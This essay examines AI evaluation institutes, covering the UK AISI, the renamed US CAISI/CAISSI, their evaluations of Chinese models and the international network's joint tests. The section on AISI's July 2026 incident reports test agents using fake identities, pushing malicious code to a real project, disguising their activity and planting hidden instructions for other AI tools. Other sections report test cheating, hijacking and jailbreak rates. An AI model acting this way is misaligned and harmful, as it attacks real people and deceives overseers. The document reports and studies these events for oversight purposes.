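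A firm that supplies several testers can repeat one mistake across all of them. If developers are its main customers, it also has a commercial reason to please the companies whose models it tests. The case for using such firms is that few people have the skills for this testing, and an institute would be slow to hire enough of them. AISI can limit the danger by checking the set-up and interpreting the results itself. Keeping the work in-house does not guarantee safety, as AISI found in July.

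AISI's closeness to ministers raises a different doubt. Jade Leung, its vice-chair, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office. Ministers can therefore hear about a worrying result quickly from someone they know. But an adviser who helped shape a policy may find it harder to report that it is failing. Changes to an institute's mandate can also add to the suspicion that politics guides its work.

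Parliament provides some outside scrutiny. On 13 October 2026 MPs asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind how they worked with AISI, and then questioned AISI and senior officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) says the inquiry will test the accounts of government and industry against independent evidence. MPs can expose weak answers this way, but British civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, so AISI's staff are not free to criticise government policy at hearings.

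### AISI's own agents attack real people

In the July 2026 incident, agents with open internet access and no cyber safeguards acted against people outside a routine test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Nine of those runs used Claude Mythos 5, and the tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs in total. AISI found no such actions in the 44 runs that used the other five models.

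Most of the activity came from the Mythos 5 agent that used invented identities to push malicious code into a real open-source project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI coding tools to follow. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

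On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI described the behaviour as exactly the kind it exists to uncover. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". Both descriptions are fair. The test revealed something new about the models, but AISI had set out to measure hacking skill and noticed the attacks through general security checks, up to three days after they began.

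AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made it appear that the agent could not solve the task without going beyond the exercise. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that a model trained to behave well would need that instruction. It also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. AISI also had a recent warning in its own finding, published on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, that models cheated in its cyber tests, sometimes by attacking machines outside the exercise.

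AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert, naming both models and describing its own errors. By then it had told GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place, and contacted others affected. By 1 October AISI had tightened its security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and reviewed how it designs its tests, though more work remained. It also promised to search past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

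Outside checks on this account are limited. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review it independently, but METR does not appear to have published a review. Anthropic published its own analysis on 23 October, the same day as AISI's follow-up, and according to XenoSpectrum both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. Anthropic's agreement is useful, but the company was examining its own product.

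AISI reported its own failure within a week, which is a reason to trust it more, since an institute that does this probably isn't hiding much bad news. But the incident also gives developers a reason to trust it less. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards needs to know that the testers can contain it, and in July they could not. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the agents failed only because the people they targeted were vigilant.

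### How each group has acted

Developers still seemed to have some confidence in AISI after the incident. OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra within a month of the incident report, and Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos 5.1, let it test Mythos 5.2 before release. But companies may cooperate without trusting AISI much, since they gain from the testing and cooperation pleases ministers.

British ministers also supported the institute by quoting its results to Parliament and promising more money for its work, and the AI minister defended the voluntary testing system, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports. But ministers fund the institute and present it as a British achievement, which gives them a political interest in its success, so their support is weak evidence that its findings are sound.

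The wide use of Inspect among scientists suggests that they respect AISI's engineering. It doesn't show that they accept AISI's conclusions, because a researcher can use the software to challenge a result as easily as to confirm it. Researchers could measure trust more directly by using surveys or interviews to ask officials, developers and scientists which of AISI's findings they would act on without checking.

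## Changes of name and mandate in Britain and the United States

Politicians renamed the two best-known institutes three times in under two years. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the British institute's name in February 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed US AISI's name to CAISI that June. CAISI became CAISSI after President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to stop saying "artificial intelligence". A new name may not affect an institute's work, so it matters more whether each institute then studied different subjects, lost staff or published different results.

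### Britain drops bias from the remit

Kyle announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. He said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI. Kyle added that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with dropping a subject.

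AISI had done some work on bias. Its founding document listed biased outputs and discrimination among the effects it would test for. In an experiment it described in early 2024, models gave young people different career advice depending on their class and sex. Nothing similar appears among the ten achievements that Beaumont listed for 2025, when he wrote that the institute had moved to a "clearer, more focused remit". British regulators can still act against a company whose software discriminates, but they don't get to test unreleased models.

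Excluding freedom of speech from its remit affected AISI much less, because it had never been responsible for deciding what people or chatbots may say. Kyle may have had an American audience in mind, since Vice President JD Vance criticised European governments over free speech at the same conference on the same day.

AISI kept working on most other subjects. In 2025 it built a set of tests for early signs of self-replication, tried out ways to detect sandbagging and expanded its alignment tests. That July it launched a fund of about £15 million for outside research on alignment. All this work concerns models acting against their makers' intentions, a problem that "safety" describes at least as well as "security". AISI also continued work that neither Kyle's list nor the word "security" obviously covers. It published studies of political persuasion and of people who use chatbots for emotional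 purposes, and its late-2025 partnership with Google DeepMind includes research on AI's effect on economic activity.

The British change therefore dropped one subject, added criminal misuse, and left the rest of the programme largely unchanged. There was no purge of staff, and Beaumont reported that the team had grown during the year. When Andy Burnham's government broke up AISI's parent department in 2026, it moved the institute but kept its name.

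### The American institute becomes CAISI

US AISI had a less secure start to 2025. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed a replacement requiring senior advisers to review every policy and action agencies had taken under the old order, and to write an action plan. US AISI was an obvious candidate for closure because it had been founded in the same week as Biden's order.

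Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in early February and later joined Anthropic. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners new instructions that no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". The institute was still called the AI Safety Institute at the time.

Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. He justified the change by saying that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that innovators should no longer have to put up with it. The announcement also gave the centre its instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" and its duty to oppose burdensome foreign regulation. The word "demonstrable" suits hacking, which testers can measure, better than dangers that nobody has yet observed. In 2025 it seemed to leave little room for work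 on loss of control. By late 2026 agents had attacked real people during tests, so some of those dangers would now qualify as demonstrable.

America's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 and gave CAISI most of its current work. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan directs the centre to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI is also to assess the abilities of American and "adversary" systems, how widely people use foreign ones, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or foreign influence that come with using adversary AI. The plan called for checking Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide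 for companies.

Axios recalled in May 2026 that people had expected CAISI to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI. It continued testing instead, and that spring it signed the renegotiated and additional agreements with developers. Much of the technical work has also stayed the same. CAISI still uses Inspect, the British institute's software, to test AI agents.

One project continued through both American changes of name. In February 2025 the institute agreed to do joint research with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the first result, a benchmark called DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the questions right, and the best got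 about 67%. Models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous. The government chose chemistry as the subject, which would have been an equally natural choice for the AI Safety Institute.

The published work has changed more. US AISI's joint reports with its British counterpart in late 2024 covered American models. Since the June 2025 renaming, NIST has published full evaluations of several Chinese models, using American models for comparison. CAISI still tested American models before release, but it shared those results mostly with developers and other agencies.

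### "Super intelligence" and the third name

Trump signed the order behind the latest name on 29 September 2026. He had proposed the idea at the UN General Assembly the week before, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. Of more than 50,000 votes, 65% went to "super", and the order cites no other consultation. The White House justified the change by saying that the old name implied that the tools merely copy human thinking.

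Agencies must use the new term, "super intelligence", in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Legally, the term means whatever American law already defines as AI, and Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress. NIST's main web page on the technology, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and was last changed the day after the order. One of its first links still leads to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

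Reporters and commentators disagreed about the motive for the order. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called it an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) noted that it followed a White House summit with leading technology executives, who signed a separate accord. Jason Blazakis argued in a Talking Points Memo opinion article, *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), that the president had entered a dispute over whether such technology would bring utopia or disaster. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field.

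The order has defenders. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond explained why the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had renamed its own AI programme. He wrote that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from chess engines to spam filters, whereas "super intelligence" refers to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects. This distinction is useful, but the order does not make it, so even a spam filter counts as super intelligence under the order. In *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) reported that some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate.

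The order changed the name of the centre at NIST and little else that outsiders can see. CAISSI has the same tasks that CAISI had. The new name does make its work slightly harder to interpret, because an official who sees "super intelligence" in the title of a government report can't tell from that phrase whether the testers examined an ordinary chatbot or something far more capable.

### The first evaluation of DeepSeek

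CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the best place to look for political influence on evidence, because the government had already said what it hoped to win. The first, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), some public and some private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

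The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models easier to misuse. It tested them for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. CAISI also tried a common jailbreaking technique, which words requests to get past a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

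Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking and jailbreaking results give businesses good reason to be careful with DeepSeek. However, performance and price are commercial matters, and being slightly worse at mathematics does not make a model a threat.

Two of the findings deserve less weight than the security tests. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. This is useful information about DeepSeek, but the test covers only one government's claims, so American models were always likely to do well. CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. The comparison includes no other American models, and prices change within months.

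### From Kimi K2 to DeepSeek V4

In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in CAISI's test when questioned in Chinese, but with only 7% in English and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic.

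CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking less favorably than the test results warranted. It called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Both models scored 40% on one cyber benchmark, but on the other Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7%. On one set of mathematics problems, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%. CAISI published all these figures, so readers who went past the summary could correct the impression it gave.

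The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, was better. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the lag at about eight months.

CAISI reached that number with a method from educational testing, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as an exam question with a difficulty *δ*, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability that a model solves a task is

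*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

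The single score conceals how uneven the model is.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (not public) | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
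| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the American models in mathematics and science. Most of the eight-month lag comes from the last three benchmarks. Counting only mathematics would give a much shorter lag, and counting only hacking might give a longer one. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, which is a reasonable choice, but it doesn't follow from the data. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the tasks.

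CAISI committed itself to the whole set of benchmarks before it saw the results, to counter any suspicion that it had picked ones on which the Chinese model did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly. An outside organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote the abstract reasoning tasks. PortBench is harder to defend to an outsider because CAISI built it and has kept it private, as AISI does with many of its own questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of similar skills. This would be expected if developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, but it could also mean that PortBench requires a different kind of programming.

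CAISI's finding on price conflicted with the message of the previous autumn. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI listed this among its key findings, which suggests that it was not writing only what Lutnick wanted to hear.

### The latest results, from July 2026

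CAISI released two more assessments in July 2026, after the White House had reportedly told it to pause its public reports. The first covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. NIST (2026) described the model's security as mixed. It blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did and would help with cyber attacks, but it seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting hijacking and jailbreaking. NIST added that anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however good they are.

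The latest evaluation, published on 23 July, is the joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The two institutes concentrated on cyber ability. They used AISI's simulated company network, called The Last Ones, and a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University called ExploitBench. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in the software that runs web code in Chrome. A model has to turn the flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches.

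| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average in the first row comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 did worse than the American models in every comparison, and the gap is clearest for the most serious kind of attack. NIST was justified in calling Kimi K3's performance significantly below that of the leading American models.

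The same assessment found that Kimi K3 finished the whole of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. No model had done so before that spring, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 by 27 July. The best American models were far more reliable, finishing in six or seven attempts out of ten, but an attacker can try more than once. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The American models ran with their safeguards off, but the versions on public sale have them on.

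The institutes reasonably called the assessment preliminary. They based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, but scored the other models on a wider range of tasks. Difficulties in hosting Kimi K3 had limited the tests they could run.

### Do the evaluations serve trade policy?

The case that they do starts with which models are evaluated. The Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models and to assess international competition. A buyer can therefore learn from the American government how often jailbreaks work on a DeepSeek model, but will find it much harder to get a comparable official score for each of the leading American models. Even if every score is accurate, publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models and seldom those of American ones will favor American models in the market.

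Advocates of tougher policy have used CAISI's results. A writer for Just Security counted five CAISI reports on Chinese models and cited them in an argument for "direct action to degrade China’s AI developers". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models on 20 November. In it, the chairmen compared the models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress later paid to remove from American networks. The report's first group of recommendations was headed "Build the American Alternative".

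However, the committee concluded that businesses were adopting Chinese open models for their low cost and near-frontier performance, and that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the price buyers wanted. This contrasts with Lutnick's claim 14 months earlier that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". CAISI's finding in May about DeepSeek V4 Pro's price was consistent with the committee's conclusion.

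Other people can repeat many of the measurements, which is the best argument in their defence. Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and run it on the public benchmarks, which is impossible for an unreleased American model. The British institute, which has no duty to promote American technology, put its name to the Kimi K3 results. It separately estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both this estimate and CAISI's eight months are consistent with a real Chinese lag, though the institutes compared different models and CAISI also covered four other subjects.

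The charge therefore applies to the selection and presentation, and much less to the scores. A company choosing a model can rely on CAISI's jailbreaking and hijacking figures for the versions it tested, but the shortage of published scores for American models does not show that they lack comparable faults.

### Directors and staff

Political interference is easier to see in the centre's appointments. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher from Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He left after four days, and MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials had asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. At the time the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

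There is a reasonable case for caution about such an appointment, since Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024 and would have been in charge of testing its next model. Officials could have kept him away from Anthropic's models, or asked about the conflict before they appointed him. If the Post's account is right, they objected to this particular employer only after he had started, which looks more like a result of the quarrel than of a rule about conflicts of interest.

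Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning too, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the departure abrupt. The department, as quoted there, said only that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would continue to oversee the centre. This evidence doesn't establish that Fall left for political reasons. His exit left CAISI without a director of its own for the second time that year.

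The centre's assessments were still coming out when Fall's resignation was reported. NIST released the one on GLM-5.2 three days before the news and the one on Kimi K3 three days after it. Scientists can finish projects already under way without a director, but recruiting their successors is harder, especially when the best-qualified people work at companies that the White House may come into conflict with.

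Job losses across NIST added to the strain. By May 2025 the agency had about 420 fewer employees, after voluntary departure schemes and cuts among staff on probation. By early 2026 it had lost more than 700 jobs, according to CyberScoop (2026). The president's budget request for 2026 would have cut its funding by 28%, from $1,157 million to $832 million. These figures cover the whole agency, and no public breakdown shows how many of the lost jobs were in the AI centre. They suggest that the centre lost staff partly because NIST as a whole was shrinking, and not only because of a judgement on the centre's work.

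### Survival and narrowing

On one reading, renaming saved the institutes by making them useful to governments that disliked the word "safety". The American case fits this reading well. An administration that had revoked Biden's order and was shrinking NIST could easily have abolished a Biden-era institute, but gave it new tasks instead. By July 2026 CyberScoop was describing it as a key hub for assessing threats from AI systems, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted to make it a permanent part of NIST. Testing had become acceptable to people who still disliked regulation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June order that set up classified testing, opens by praising the president for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers.

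The survival argument is weaker for Britain, where the government showed no sign of wanting to close its institute. The new name may have earned some goodwill in Washington. If so, the goodwill did not last. Nineteen months later, the White House asked American developers to withhold their models from AISI.

On the second reading, each change narrowed what the institutes may look for and reminded their staff that they answer to the government. Both governments told their institutes to stop studying bias in the sense researchers usually mean, and the American government told its institute to look for ideological bias and Chinese propaganda instead. Burns's removal is the strongest evidence that the centre's standing depends on who is currently on good terms with the White House. A scientist at NIST can produce a sound measurement under these conditions, but has little say over which models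 to report on.

Both readings are right about the United States, because they compare CAISI with different alternatives. CAISI was a clear gain compared with the administration closing the institute in 2025, but it told the public less about American models than the US AISI had in 2024.

The name changes are a poor guide to when the American institute's work changed. Research partners received their new instructions while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The greatest loss of public evidence came with the reported halt of June 2026, a year after it became CAISI and several months before its name changed again. In May, CAISI had compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 by name, but its July assessment of Kimi K3 gave only an average for the leading American models, without naming them.

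## The international network of institutes

Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 as a pair, but they also belong to a ten-member network that shares methods and runs joint tests. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union proposed the network at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Their *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They committed to very little, listing steps they "may" take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together, without setting deadlines.

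The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members, unchanged since then, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join, while Kenya joined without having signed it. The United States was the first chair, and NIST said it hoped the network would help avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation.

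Shortly before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo) suggested that members try to agree on safety frameworks, which are developers' policies for handling dangerous capabilities. The network has instead worked mainly on how to test models.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a new focus on long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex (2025) more bluntly described the network in its headline as "renamed without 'safety'". By then neither the British nor the American institute had "safety"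 in its name. The new title describes the work more accurately, since the members had designed all three of their joint tests to study evaluation methods more than the models themselves.

### What each member can do

AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart. The reports on the three joint tests give a rough idea of what the other members can do, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses them to list what each institute did.

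| Member | Tests it led or co-led | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

These are minimum figures, because the first report names only its three leaders and the later ones may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work. National wealth doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Canada is rich and Kenya is not. Staffing also varied. The credits for the third test list about 14 people from Australia, 12 from Singapore, 11 from Britain, four from Kenya and three from Japan.

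Kenya's role grew over time. In the second test, its staff graded answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added risks that matter in Kenya. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own software, Moonshot, and graded them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues argue that an institute in this position takes part in testing without gaining the ability to run tests itself. There is no published evidence that Kenya could repeat the exercise by itself when a new model comes out. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

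### One model, three sets of scores

For the first test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each examined Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They chose easy public benchmarks to find out whether all three would get the same results.

The three institutes' results did not match at first. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in Singapore's. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They compared their code and records and traced the gap to differences in how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how long the model's reasoning could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

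The second disagreement was not a mistake. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage doesn't answer, to see whether a model will make up an answer. The teams scored the answers with F1, a measure that rewards both accuracy and completeness.

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
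| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| AISI | None | Basic | 73.3 |

The American team had spent more time improving its prompts, and its score was more than nine points higher than the British team's. Each team published a margin of error of less than half a point. Those margins accounted for chance but not for the testers' choices, which affected the scores far more. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* recommends reporting how scores vary across different ways of prompting the model.

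The American team also tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the team had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have caused part of the gap. Fixing this would require native speakers, whom the network's other members could supply.

### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

Singapore and Japan led the main part of the second test, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore used them to test two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. A third model graded the answers, then speakers of each language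 graded them again.

Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

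The automated grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The grader accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

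Translation caused subtler problems. Canada's team found that machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin. The team also judged answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts pointless. One prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A model that helped copy it there would have done nothing wrong, though the English answer key implied otherwise.

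Britain led a smaller cyber strand. This time the members agreed on prompts in advance and all used Inspect, AISI's testing software. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved much of the time they might have spent reconciling results.

### Agents are harder to grade

The third test, published in July 2025, examined agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members ran 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing hidden malicious instructions. A third group consisted of requests with less obvious risks, such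 as emailing private details to someone who shared a name with another contact.

The larger of two models passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These rates are much worse than the second test's, but they partly reflect a lack of skill. An agent could fail by doing harm, refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% also has a margin of error of about eight points, so small differences between languages mean little.

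Translating the tools was harder than translating the prompts. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code, the tool could break and the agent would fail for a reason unrelated to safety. Some agents also noticed that the setting was artificial. One created a fake identity for a social security application while advising the user to use such simulations "responsibly and ethically".

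Two models served as graders. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so testers could not correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

France identified one avoidable cause. The instructions told each grader to decide whether a task was malicious before judging the agent's behaviour, although the testers already knew. The graders sometimes got this wrong, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. France wrote a version of the instructions without this step.

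In the cyber strand, AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office varied one setting at a time on two open models. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million gave almost no extra successes, and running each task ten times was little better than running it five times. The choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warned that the token result might not hold for more capable models, and AISI's 2026 tests with larger budgets showed that it did not.

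### Agreed methods for governments that cannot test

Suppose a health ministry without its own testers is choosing between two chatbots to answer patients' questions in Kiswahili, and a different institute has published a score for each. The SQuAD2.0 results show that a nine-point difference could come entirely from how the institutes wrote their prompts. The ministry can't rerun either test, but if both institutes follow an agreed method, it can at least tell whether the scores are comparable.

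The network spent 2026 trying to write down such a method. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the network published in February. The members agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, report enough detail for others to repeat it, include the uncertainty in the results, and make the main findings clear to policymakers. They could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how much to disclose about methods that might also help someone misuse a model.

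The network finished a longer guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. The guide advises testers to use the same scoring rules for every model but allows them to vary the prompts when they want to see a model's best performance. It also tells them to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. Both recommendations follow directly from the joint tests.

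The guide doesn't cover agents in depth, and it excludes tests of safeguards, of how a model tends to behave and of how much it helps a novice. Institutes have found some of their most worrying results in these areas. The guide also excludes the interpretation of results, which is what a ministry without testers most needs. The network plans to turn to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

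France's institute, INESIA, published a companion paper that may be more useful to a small team. It recommends starting with the decision someone has to make, asking which results would change it, and running quick tests to see whether a deeper study is worthwhile.

Better methods will not help a ministry if the institutes withhold the results it needs. In the second joint test, the two models' safety scores in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 points. A Kenyan buyer would want to know which model did better, but the members called them "Model A" and "Model B" in the published results.

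### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also share evidence through the International AI Safety Report, which reviews existing research instead of producing new test results. The countries at the Bletchley summit asked for it in 2023. The UK government commissions it, and AISI houses the secretariat, which provides operational support. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report.

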